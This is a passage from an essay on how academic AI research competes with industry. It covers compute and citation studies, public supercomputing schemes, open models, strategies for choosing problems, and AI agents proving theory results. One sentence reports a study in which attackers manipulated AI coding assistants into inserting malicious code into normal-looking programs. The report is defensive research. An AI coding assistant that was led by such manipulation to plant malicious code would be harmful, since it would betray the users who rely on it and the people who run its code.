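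Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied a narrower field more carefully. They collected 13,921 papers from the three main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, from 2020 to 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they took the largest set of chips it reported and calculated:

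GPU capability = number of chips × peak speed of each chip

Median hardware capability rose almost fourteenfold in five years, to roughly that of four A100s. Between 2020 and 2023, the top fifth of papers by capability had 84–90% of all the reported capability each year. Those papers received 27–32% of the citations, compared with the roughly 20% expected if hardware made no difference. About 14.5% of them were among the most-cited tenth of papers, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

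The team then adjusted for year, conference, topic, team size and number of organisations, using 2,194 papers old enough to have gathered citations. Papers with ten times more hardware capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in rank. When the team ranked papers across fields in a different way, the difference shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

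But ranks may understate the effect of compute on the most cited papers. When Chen and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, ten times more computing capability was associated with 61% more citations. Both results can hold if a few enormously cited papers used large machines, because such papers greatly raise the citation count but barely change the average rank. The small effect on rank is probably the better guide for a student who wants a respectable publication record, but someone hoping to write one of the most cited papers has more reason to worry.

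Both studies found that most papers use a handful of chips, and that many influential ones do too. They differ on which aspect of hardware matters. Hao and colleagues found a closer link with processing speed than with the number of GPUs. In the later study, the number of GPUs was the more consistent predictor, and the only one with a robust link to paper awards.

Neither study shows what would happen if a given group got more chips. Successful researchers attract both citations and computing time, so some of the correlation may come from their success rather than from the chips. Experiments that groups gave up for lack of chips leave no papers to count, which would make compute look less important than it is. Hardly anyone in these samples works at a company's scale. In 2025, fewer than one in eight of the language papers that reported how many GPUs they used had used nine or more. The results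 are therefore much better evidence about the difference between one chip and eight than between eight and ten thousand. A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won an award of public computing time with those who narrowly missed one.

### What a few chips could do in 2024

Academics often assumed that they couldn't pretrain models. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they had, and then measured what it could do. Respondents typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at better-equipped institutions. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and another reported much longer waits around deadlines.

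The team timed a few steps of training for several published models and calculated how long the full training would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With default settings, four A100 GPUs would have needed 41 days. Better software cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days compared with the original 192. Some of the savings came from faster code for the same calculations, and others came from freeing memory. A program can free memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, or by splitting one copy of the model across several chips. Each chip can then process more examples at once.

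The gains shrank quickly as models grew. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would still have taken 77 days on eight A100s. The survey was small and some respondents were recruited through social media, so its percentages are rough. The study is better evidence that a patient group could run controlled pretraining experiments on small models, which help show why a method works. Even in 2024, it offered no way to train frontier models.

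### Public supercomputers

Governments can buy supercomputers that no university department could afford and share them among researchers. The American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers time on existing public supercomputers and on services that companies contribute. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but that the National Science Foundation is now making it permanent.

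In September 2026 the foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations center for NAIRR. The center will build a single portal, coordinate the suppliers, train users and help them with technical problems, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. This is useful, especially for universities without their own engineers, but the money is for running the scheme, so new chips have to come from elsewhere. One source is Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech (2026) is opening to researchers across the country with NSF support.

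NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the results. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code into normal-looking programs. Researchers at Cornell built a simulated world of ropes and found that AI systems could handle simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. NSF chose these examples to promote its own program, but they address real research questions, and a company that sells coding assistants might be reluctant to publish the first result.

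The best public estimate of NAIRR's size comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which calculated in 2024 that the machines in the initial pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 by the end of that year. NAIRR's users also got only part of each machine's time. Their combined time would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, once, but not enough to train GPT-4. Nearly nine-tenths of the capacity came from a single supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October.

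Britain has concentrated its money on fewer machines. Its AI Research Resource started with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips, according to OECD records. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports on a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultants London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, though people given free computing time have an incentive to speak well of it.

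A British academic can now get almost as many GPU-hours as OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft run used. The entry route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. A larger award, described in a call that Startup Networks reposted, offers 50,000 to 150,000 over six months, on chips several times faster than those OpenAI used. Under both calls, "no funding is provided", so a group can win computing time worth several hundred thousand dollars and still have nobody to write the software.

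In continental Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the European Union and national governments, allocates time on a network of supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It could in principle deliver 72 million GPU-hours in about four months, but only if the climate scientists and physicists who also use it gave up all their time on it for that period. Switzerland has a machine with about 10,000 chips and has reserved a large share of it for AI.

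Universities could also lend one another idle computing time and keep a verifiable record of who used what, as Klosowski (2026) proposes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. He runs a venture that builds infrastructure for such arrangements, so he has an interest in the idea. Sharing idle time suits small jobs, such as testing a finished model, but is poorly suited to pretraining, because the chips in a large run exchange data constantly and need very fast connections. In the 2024 survey, 41% of academics could not combine even two machines in their own institution's cluster.

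His other suggestion makes better use of universities' strengths. Several hospitals could train a shared model on their patient records by sending only the changes to the model, so the records would stay where they are. A company with far more chips may have no access to those records.

### Models that universities and non-profits build

A group that cannot train a large model may not need to if somebody it trusts has trained one and published everything. Fully open models let researchers look up what data a model was trained on, restart the training from an intermediate point, or change one part of the training process and measure the effect.

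Ai2's OLMo family is the best known. Its largest recent versions have 32 billion parameters, and Stanford HAI reported that one of them matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Grok 4 was among the leading models in mid-2025, so on those tests a non-profit was less than a year behind. Such benchmarks favour mathematics and code, where a small model can do well after intensive post-training. The gap was wider in general knowledge and long tasks. Ai2 also avoids the difficulty with doctoral students because it employs salaried researchers and engineers. Its success is therefore better evidence of what a well-funded non-profit can do than of what a university can.

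Marin, which Percy Liang's group at Stanford launched in 2025, is closer to a university project. It publishes its experiments as they happen, including the failures, and outsiders can propose their own. Its first model, with eight billion parameters, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 base model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests, about ten months after Llama 3.1 was released. Marin's public record may also help with the problem of credit, since anyone can see who ran each experiment. But Marin relies on chips that Google donates.

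Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used public money alone to train Apertus (2025), a language model with versions of eight billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same amount Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. Apertus covers more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, which few companies have a commercial reason to serve. It was well behind the best commercial models of its time in general ability.

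Other researchers later reuse parts of these projects. For *Hubble*, a study of memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained new models with OLMo's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and an openly available collection of web text.

### Is public compute always too small?

Critics of public compute can point to falling rankings and strained capacity as well as to Meta's 350,000 chips. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The British scheme had enough capacity at first, but Salmon reports that demand now seems to be reaching the system's limits, partly because the government has begun giving time to start-ups. In Australia, researchers across all sciences asked for nearly three times the supercomputer time on offer, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights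 Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

Britain plans to expand its scheme twentyfold by 2030, as part of up to £2 billion of spending on public compute, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The consultants Technopolis expect demand for AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031. Even if Isambard-AI ran without a fault for a year on a single project, it would provide only 48 million GPU-hours, two-thirds of the total for the run in the last row of the table above.

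This is a convincing argument against trying to build a frontier model with public money, but the case for public compute doesn't depend on building one. Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect, such as understanding and testing large models, making them safer, and building models for neglected diseases or less common languages. On this view, a public machine is large enough if researchers can use it to answer the question they are studying.

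Hubble, a set of paired language models trained by Wei and colleagues, is a good example. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, which matters for copyright, privacy and benchmarks whose answers have leaked. Outsiders can rarely tell why a company's model memorised a sentence, for instance whether the sentence was simple or appeared hundreds of times in the training data. To study this, Wei and colleagues trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and test questions added. Each addition was repeated a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256.

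They found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the whole collection. A password that appears once is less likely to be memorised by a model trained on 500 billion tokens than by one trained on 100 billion. Models also tended to forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by diluting sensitive material in a larger collection and placing it early in training.

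The project used 200,000 A100 GPU-hours through NAIRR, worth $500,000 at the rate assumed above. That is more than the cost of the Minecraft run, which Togelius and Yannakakis considered beyond even the most prestigious academic grants, but a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier run. Most university groups could not have bought this much computing time, but a national scheme could provide it.

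The reply has limits, because some questions need scale. Hubble's largest models have eight billion parameters and were trained on a thirtieth as much text as Llama 3, so its results may not carry over exactly to much larger systems. Researchers also can't use models of this size to study an ability that only frontier models have. NAIRR's supply of computing power is also insecure. Hubble ran on Nvidia's cloud service, and slides from a 2026 event at ISI, a research institute of the University of Southern California, list that service, along with Amazon's and Google's, as "on pause".

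The research that public compute can support also depends on how a scheme divides it. A year of Isambard-AI would cover almost 4,800 projects at the entry-level limit of 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 240 projects the size of Hubble. Funders who report their success in numbers of users have a reason to prefer small awards. These are enough for learning to use a supercomputer or fine-tuning a model, but a team that wanted to repeat Hubble with larger models would need many times more, and the scheme would have to turn away other applicants to provide it.

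## Which problems should academics choose?

In February 2020, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a public debate at its annual conference in New York on the proposition that academics should focus on research problems "not of immediate interest to industry". AlQuraishi and Weber had already given similar advice to people in their own fields, but this proposition applied to all of academic AI.

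Smith (2020) called the debate "light-hearted" in *Watch the panel discussions and invited talks from #AAAI20*. AAAI described the speakers only as "luminaries from both industry and academia". The moderator, Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia, asked the audience to vote on Twitter before and after the debate, in posts that the news site AIhub collected. According to AAAI, teams at the previous year's debate were to argue "as forcefully as they can" whatever their own views, so a speaker's side would have been weak evidence of their opinion anyway.

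The case for the proposition rests on three premises:

1. Companies will solve the problems that interest them, with or without academics.
2. Academics who work on those problems therefore add little.
3. Some of the problems that companies neglect are worth solving.

Academics may still be the first to solve a problem that interests companies if the obstacle is a missing idea rather than a shortage of chips. Companies do solve many problems that interest them, such as protein structure prediction, but interest doesn't guarantee a solution. Drug companies had wanted better protein structures for decades before DeepMind arrived. Every company that sells a language model would like it to stop making up facts, and none has fully achieved this.

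It is also hard to predict what will interest companies. Kahn (2019), in *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I*, forecast that companies would keep refining narrow, data-hungry algorithms while academics turned to software that learns more like people do. OpenAI published GPT-3 about six months later, and companies were soon spending far more on general-purpose systems than universities ever had. An academic who moved into general language ability in 2020, expecting companies to stick to narrow tools, would soon have been competing with them.

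Academics also can't simply take basic research and leave the applications to companies. The two are hard to separate in AI, as the transformer showed, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* predicts that companies will keep doing both.

The claim that academics add little is the weakest of the three. If a company solves a problem but keeps its method secret, the next group to solve it can be the first to explain how. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and outside groups, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, published similar methods within months. OpenFold also showed how much a group can learn by rebuilding an existing system.

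The third premise is true, but it doesn't help anyone find the right problems, since companies also ignore many that are trivial or hopeless. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman describes the neglected questions that universities ought to pursue as too speculative, long-term or geographically spread out to appeal to shareholders. A useful test is to ask why companies are staying away. Neglect is little evidence of a problem's value either way if the people who would benefit can't pay, or if the answer would embarrass the company, but it is a warning if nobody can think of a way to start.

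### Who would check the companies' work?

If academics left every topic that interests companies, the companies that sell the most widely used AI systems would be almost the only ones studying them. Research on social media gives some idea of the danger. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the published work it examined. The ties were most common in research on how misinformation spreads and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms, which is more likely to reveal harm the platforms cause. This doesn't prove that companies steered anyone, since researchers who study platforms critically may refuse industry money or never be offered it, but the companies' support still went mainly to other questions.

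The objection is much weaker if academics choose by question instead of by topic. A company has more interest in building a better reasoning model than in showing that its training method does less than people think. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University examined reinforcement learning, the technique behind the new reasoning models, in which a model gets a reward for each correct answer. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. The training had apparently made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones. A team at Nvidia soon reported that longer training did extend what a model could solve, so the question remained open, but a university group had raised it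 about one of the most commercially important methods in the field.

Work like this requires people who know the current models well. Brookings argues that academics who can neither access companies' systems nor build competing ones will struggle to explain why the companies' systems give biased results. A professor who stopped working on language models in 2020 to avoid the competition would be a poor judge of one today. The proposition is therefore better advice for an individual than for a whole department, which needs at least a few people who follow the companies' work closely.

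### Has industry narrowed AI research?

Moving to neglected problems matters more if other researchers are crowding into the same few. A 2021 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, warned that closer ties between universities and companies might reduce attention to longer-term problems. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) tried to measure such a change.

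They started with 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted online by August 2020, picked out the ones on AI, and used software to sort their contents into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One measure captures how evenly research is spread over the topics, and another how different the topics are from one another. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

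diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1. If research is evenly divided between them, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 90% of the research goes to one topic, the index falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, even though both topics still exist.

The diversity of research topics rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, according to the measures that account for each topic's share. Papers with a company author were less diverse than other papers on every measure. Companies focused on topics such as advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics processors, while academics did relatively more work on health, law and ethics. Papers involving companies also received about twice as many citations on average, and 60% of them had a university co-author, so companies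 could influence far more research than they wrote.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Diversity levelled off rather than fell, and it did so while deep learning was beating older methods on one task after another, which would have drawn researchers in without any help from companies. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and that some diversity may only reflect inertia or a lack of skills. They also ran 18 versions of a comparison of 188 organisations, allowing for the number of papers each published. Judging by the t-values they report, the difference between companies and other organisations is statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. Their data also end two years before ChatGPT was released.

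*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) used a later and smaller sample of about 9,250 papers with published code, from four branches of AI. Purely academic papers covered a wider range of topics than those with industry authors. Papers with even one industry author tended to combine topics in more conventional ways, and mixed academic-industry teams chose topics much as companies did. The field did not converge overall, despite the paper's title, because purely academic teams wrote almost 80% of the papers and still worked differently. Mixed teams did best on citations and code popularity, which gives academics a reason to join them. The study cannot establish whether company partners change what academics work on or academics who already like those topics find company partners.

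Narrow research can still be original. In a study by Liang and colleagues, listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, industrial teams disrupted earlier work more often and proposed more record-setting models than academic teams. However, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with Big Tech funding are more insular in what they cite and rely more on recent work.

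The most worrying evidence is about the universities that might have kept the field diverse. Klinger and colleagues found that MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research profiles, alongside Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. They suggest that smaller universities may be preserving the variety. But Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, estimated that smaller universities published fewer papers at the main AI conferences than they would have if deep learning had not suddenly succeeded in 2012. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the conferences outside AI to estimate how much each group of institutions would have published. The 50 top-ranked universities published about 40 more papers a year per conference than estimated, and large technology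 firms 44 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

The estimate depends on the other conferences being a fair comparison, but it is closer to a causal test than anything in the studies of topics. If both findings hold, the universities most likely to work on unusual problems are also the least represented at the main conferences.

### The risk of being overtaken

A researcher choosing between a popular problem and a neglected one has to consider the chance of being overtaken, meaning that a better-resourced group publishes a stronger result on the same problem first. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of finishing first is:

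(1 − monthly risk)^(number of months)

If the risk that another group finishes first is 5% a month, as it might be on a popular problem, an 18-month project has a 40% chance of finishing first and a six-month project has a 74% chance. If the risk is 1% a month, as it might be on a neglected problem, the 18-month project has an 83% chance. An 18-month project on a neglected problem can therefore be worth half as much as one on a popular problem and still have about the same expected value.

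| Project | Monthly risk | Chance of finishing first | Value if first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular problem, 18 months | 5% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Neglected problem, 18 months | 1% | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

Publishing in stages also helps. Suppose the popular project splits into three parts of equal value, and the researcher publishes one every six months. The parts have chances of 0.74, 0.54 and 0.40 of appearing before the company's result, so the expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.56. This works only if each part is worth publishing by itself.

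The near tie in the table holds only if an overtaken project is worthless, which is seldom true. Its author can still explain the company's result, replicate it or show where it fails. If an overtaken project keeps even a fifth of its value, the popular problem is ahead again, by 0.52 to 0.43. Someone who would enjoy analyzing the company's model risks less by choosing a popular topic than someone who only wants to be first.

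The calculation also equates a result's value to its author with its value to the world. If a company has a 5% chance each month of solving a problem, it will take 20 months on average, so an academic who solves it first brings the answer forward by about 20 months. If the chance is 1%, the gain is about 100 months. Multiplying the months gained by the academic's chance of success and the value of the problem gives about 8 for the popular problem and 42 for the neglected one. So two projects that look equally good for a career can differ fivefold in what they add to knowledge.

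These rates are made up, and a real researcher would have to guess them. The real rates also change. A company may announce a new team halfway through a project, and AI models now produce new results in theoretical subjects where no company has a team. The calculations also leave out the chance that the project fails, which may well be higher for a neglected problem because there is less earlier work to build on.

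### What Togelius and Yannakakis suggest

Togelius and Yannakakis, who warned academics against competing on scale, also list other options, without ranking them. One is to give up on having much impact and publish technical details in mid-tier journals, which they think works best for people with secure jobs and little interest in promotion. Apart from start-ups and working with companies, most of the others involve choosing different problems. Both are tenured and made their names in AI for video games, which few large companies took seriously, so they are recommending a path that worked for them.

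Academics could run smaller experiments, using toy problems that contain little beyond the difficulty being studied, so that a new method's advantage is visible without a huge network. In 2025 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon designed simple puzzles that require a model to plan a pattern before producing it. They found that training a model to predict only the next token made it less original on these puzzles than training it to predict several tokens together. The finding concerns the way nearly all language models are trained, and a student could repeat the experiments.

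Small experiments can also start from somebody else's large model. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on only 1,000 worked solutions. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some competition mathematics. The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $20 at the price used earlier. But Alibaba had paid for the original training, and the worked solutions came from a Google model. Small experiments also have less obvious drawbacks. Toy problems attract less press and perhaps less funding, and language tasks are hard to simplify beyond a certain point. Reinforcement learning, which Togelius and Yannakakis suggest for people without large datasets, can still use a lot of compute because the program learns by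 trial and error.

Researchers can also analyse existing models. Some look for the internal mechanisms that produce a behaviour, while others try to break things, a role the essay calls the "gadfly". AIhub reported in September 2026 on a method for removing chosen training examples from an image generator. The researchers found that generated pictures become harder to trace to particular examples as the training set grows. This matters to artists who want to know whether a model copied them.

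Analysis adds no new capability, and its results may apply only to the model studied. For example, in 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained one of Alibaba's mathematical models with random rewards, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards generally failed to improve models from Meta and Ai2. Many academics had been testing new training methods on Alibaba's models alone, and some of their gains may have been due more to those models than to the methods.

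Specialised domains offer more protection, because the scarce resource is often expert knowledge or unusual data. In 2025 Mladen Popović and colleagues at the University of Groningen published Enoch, a program that estimates the age of the Dead Sea Scrolls from their handwriting. They trained it on 24 manuscripts with radiocarbon dates and used it to date 135 others. Handwriting experts judged 79% of its estimates realistic. A company with far more compute could not have obtained more scrolls. The bumblebee survey that AIhub described in September 2026 is similar, but its experts are ecologists rather than historians. It uses remote cameras and semi-automated identification.

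Experts in other fields are often nearby. Togelius and Yannakakis write that one of them met an anthropologist and an analytical chemist in a corridor and began planning joint projects with them. Such work may do a lot for archaeology or ecology but little for AI, and the big AI conferences often reject it as outside their readers' interests. Togelius and Yannakakis suggest starting a new community with its own meetings, as they did in games research, but this takes more years than a doctoral student has.

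A bolder choice is an idea that most experts expect to fail. If it does fail, a company loses money, but a university group may at least learn something. Neural networks survived for decades because a few people kept working on them when theory and experiment both seemed to be against them. More recently, most reinforcement learning programs used networks of two to five layers, and researchers generally thought that more would not help. In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Princeton and the Warsaw University of Technology trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated environments, and improved performance between twofold and fiftyfold on a range of tasks. Their paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS.

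For every success like this there are failures that nobody hears about. Even the successes can take longer than a researcher's career. Klinger and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who took comfort from the history of backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights. It was elegant mathematics that had few uses for decades, until computers were powerful enough, and he thought his own students' work "might take another couple decades".

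Finally, academics can do work that a company would avoid to protect its reputation. Togelius once helped build a writing assistant that assumed every user wanted to sound like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire. The joke had a serious purpose, because ordinary writing assistants also push people towards a single, supposedly neutral style. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked over 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 language models. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on most of the questions. No company would have been eager to publish those results, though OpenAI and Anthropic released political-bias tests of their own models later that year.

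Companies sometimes avoid a project for good reasons. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to see whether they could change people's minds. Some comments used invented identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Togelius and Yannakakis say they are not recommending unethical research. But the Zurich team had been through an ethics review, so a university's approval doesn't guarantee that a project is ethical.

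### Putting ideas first

With many of these suggestions, a reviewer may dismiss a small experiment as a toy. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes a different standard called "Ideas First". He thinks machine-learning research has split into work aimed at raising benchmark scores and theory about idealised models that may not resemble real ones. He says reviewers also apply a "complexity premium", treating large models and intricate mathematics as signs of depth.

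Under his proposal, a paper would begin with an idea about how learning systems behave, including where the idea should stop working. The author would then derive a signature, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and design an experiment to test for it. The experiment would include a case where the pattern should be absent. The paper would succeed if it gave a clear answer, whether or not it set a record.

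Mixup, a training method from 2018, is one of his examples. It trains a model on blends of two examples, such as a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. This is meant to make the model behave more smoothly between examples, so its prediction should shift steadily from cat to dog as the blend changes. Researchers can check this without a leaderboard by plotting a modest model's prediction against the mixture.

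One objection to Diaz-Rodriguez's framework is that researchers may unintentionally design a tailored experiment to confirm their favourite idea, which is harder to do with a shared benchmark. He replies that explicit predictions and control cases can make tailored experiments just as rigorous. That is plausible if researchers fix the prediction before they see the data, which his framework encourages but doesn't enforce. Another objection is that fairness to poorer universities is a matter for funders and should not affect what counts as good evidence. He answers that a standard that excludes most researchers also excludes their ideas.

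His proposal is most convincing for questions about mechanisms that already appear in small models. He would let authors decline a request to test a frontier model if the pattern is clear in a smaller one, which is reasonable if they claim nothing about frontier models. But some behaviour appears only in very large models, and readers will often care most about those models. The complexity premium may also be smaller than he believes, since the accepted and rejected papers that Hao and colleagues compared differed little in compute. Reviewers may ask for bigger experiments more often than they reject papers for lacking them.

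### Why researchers still choose safe topics

A researcher can agree with this advice and still be right to ignore it. For example, a doctoral student might have time for four projects and need three good papers to get a job. Safe projects each have an 80% chance of producing a paper. Risky ones have a 40% chance, but each success is three times as valuable to science. If a successful safe project has a value of 1, four risky projects have an expected value of 4.8, compared with 3.2 for four safe ones. But the student's chance of getting at least three papers is 82% with the safe projects and 18% with the risky ones. Because hiring depends on the number of papers, the student would take a large personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

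Togelius and Yannakakis think that the usual way of judging grant applications also favours safe, incremental work on popular topics, even though funders often ask for something "disruptive". They doubt that this will change. Reviewers can assess a modest extension of a known method fairly easily, but they have little evidence to judge a proposal by when nobody has tried anything similar.

Citations are also a poor guide to unusual work, at least in the first few years. In a 2017 study of many sciences, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%. But these papers took longer to get there and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A hiring committee that looks at citations from the last three years will miss many of them.

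Funders who want more variety also face difficulties. Klinger and colleagues point out that governments, like researchers, prefer whatever technology looks most promising now, because it is more likely to bring economic benefits soon. Applicants also know more than officials about how original their work is, and have a reason to exaggerate it. Public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies, so a grant scheme alone may not change the field's direction much.

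There is some evidence that funding rules affect the research scientists choose. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared American life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced far more highly cited papers, but also more papers that did worse than their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Because the institute chose its scientists carefully, the comparison may not have removed every difference between the groups. They were also established biology researchers, so the result is weak evidence of what a doctoral student in AI would do with the same freedom.

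A laboratory can apply the same principle on a small scale. A tenured professor can lead the risky project and take the blame if it fails, while each student contributes part of their time and keeps a safer project of their own. The professor is better placed to take the risk because they can recover from several failures if one project succeeds, while a student usually gets only one doctorate.

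## Should academics use the company's models in their own research?

A research group that cannot afford programmers can now pay the companies it competes with for models that do some of a programmer's work. The companies' newer models can act as agents, which write a program, run it, read the output and choose the next step in a loop that sometimes lasts for hours. An agent can speed up slow code, restart a failed experiment or search thousands of papers for a forgotten result. Agents thus supply some of the engineering that AlQuraishi found missing from academic laboratories in 2018.

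One person can make progress on many unsolved problems with such an agent. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (2026), Dmitry Rybin of AutoKernel describes giving an OpenAI model unsolved problems from public collections, of the kind that arise in scheduling, packing and network design. He ran one agent on each problem, for about 30 minutes on average. The agents did better than existing software, and fully solved all ten problems he chose from one collection. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results using 300 agents. However, Rybin picked the problems himself, and in a few cases the best solution was already in the literature.

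*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that cheap AI tools could give researchers at poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have, although most systems work best in English. The company's own staff also have these tools, and usually more of them. A university group may therefore do far more than it could a year ago and still fall further behind the company. Falling behind matters much less to researchers who want a question answered than to those who want to be the first to answer it.

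### The minimum spanning tree paper

Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. Any method has to look at each link at least once, so the best possible running time is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of links, *m*.

Theorists already had a linear-time method that made random choices. The best method without randomness took longer, by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. Closing the gap would make no practical difference, but theorists had tried for decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

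In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (23 November 2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song proved that a deterministic algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to *m*, the number of links in the network. Their proof concerns comparisons, the steps that determine which of two links has the lower weight. If the links form a ring, the solution is to drop the one with the highest weight, and finding it takes *m* − 1 comparisons. Other networks are harder. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the smallest number of comparisons that could be enough, but nobody knew what that number was. Khanna, Putterman and Song proved that it grows only in proportion to *m*, so the algorithm's running time does too.

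They wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Anyone could buy access to the model, so getting the result did not require a job at OpenAI. But nobody knows how many other theorists gave the same model a famous problem and got nothing useful back.

Other people improved the result within days. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) reports that Eriksson was the first to give an explicit figure for the bound, 944*m* comparisons. Zadeh, who works at the company Matroid, reduced this to 5.824*m* and proved that some networks need more than 1.641*m*. For a network with a million links, the guaranteed maximum fell from 944 million comparisons to under six million. A theorist who had planned to spend a year improving the first bound would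 have been overtaken before December.

### Theory loses its protection

Theory used to be one of the safest fields for academics who wanted to avoid competing with companies, because it needed little more than time and a whiteboard. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her. Aaronson wrote that open problems were "dropping like flies" in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, after AI also proved a conjecture in November that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

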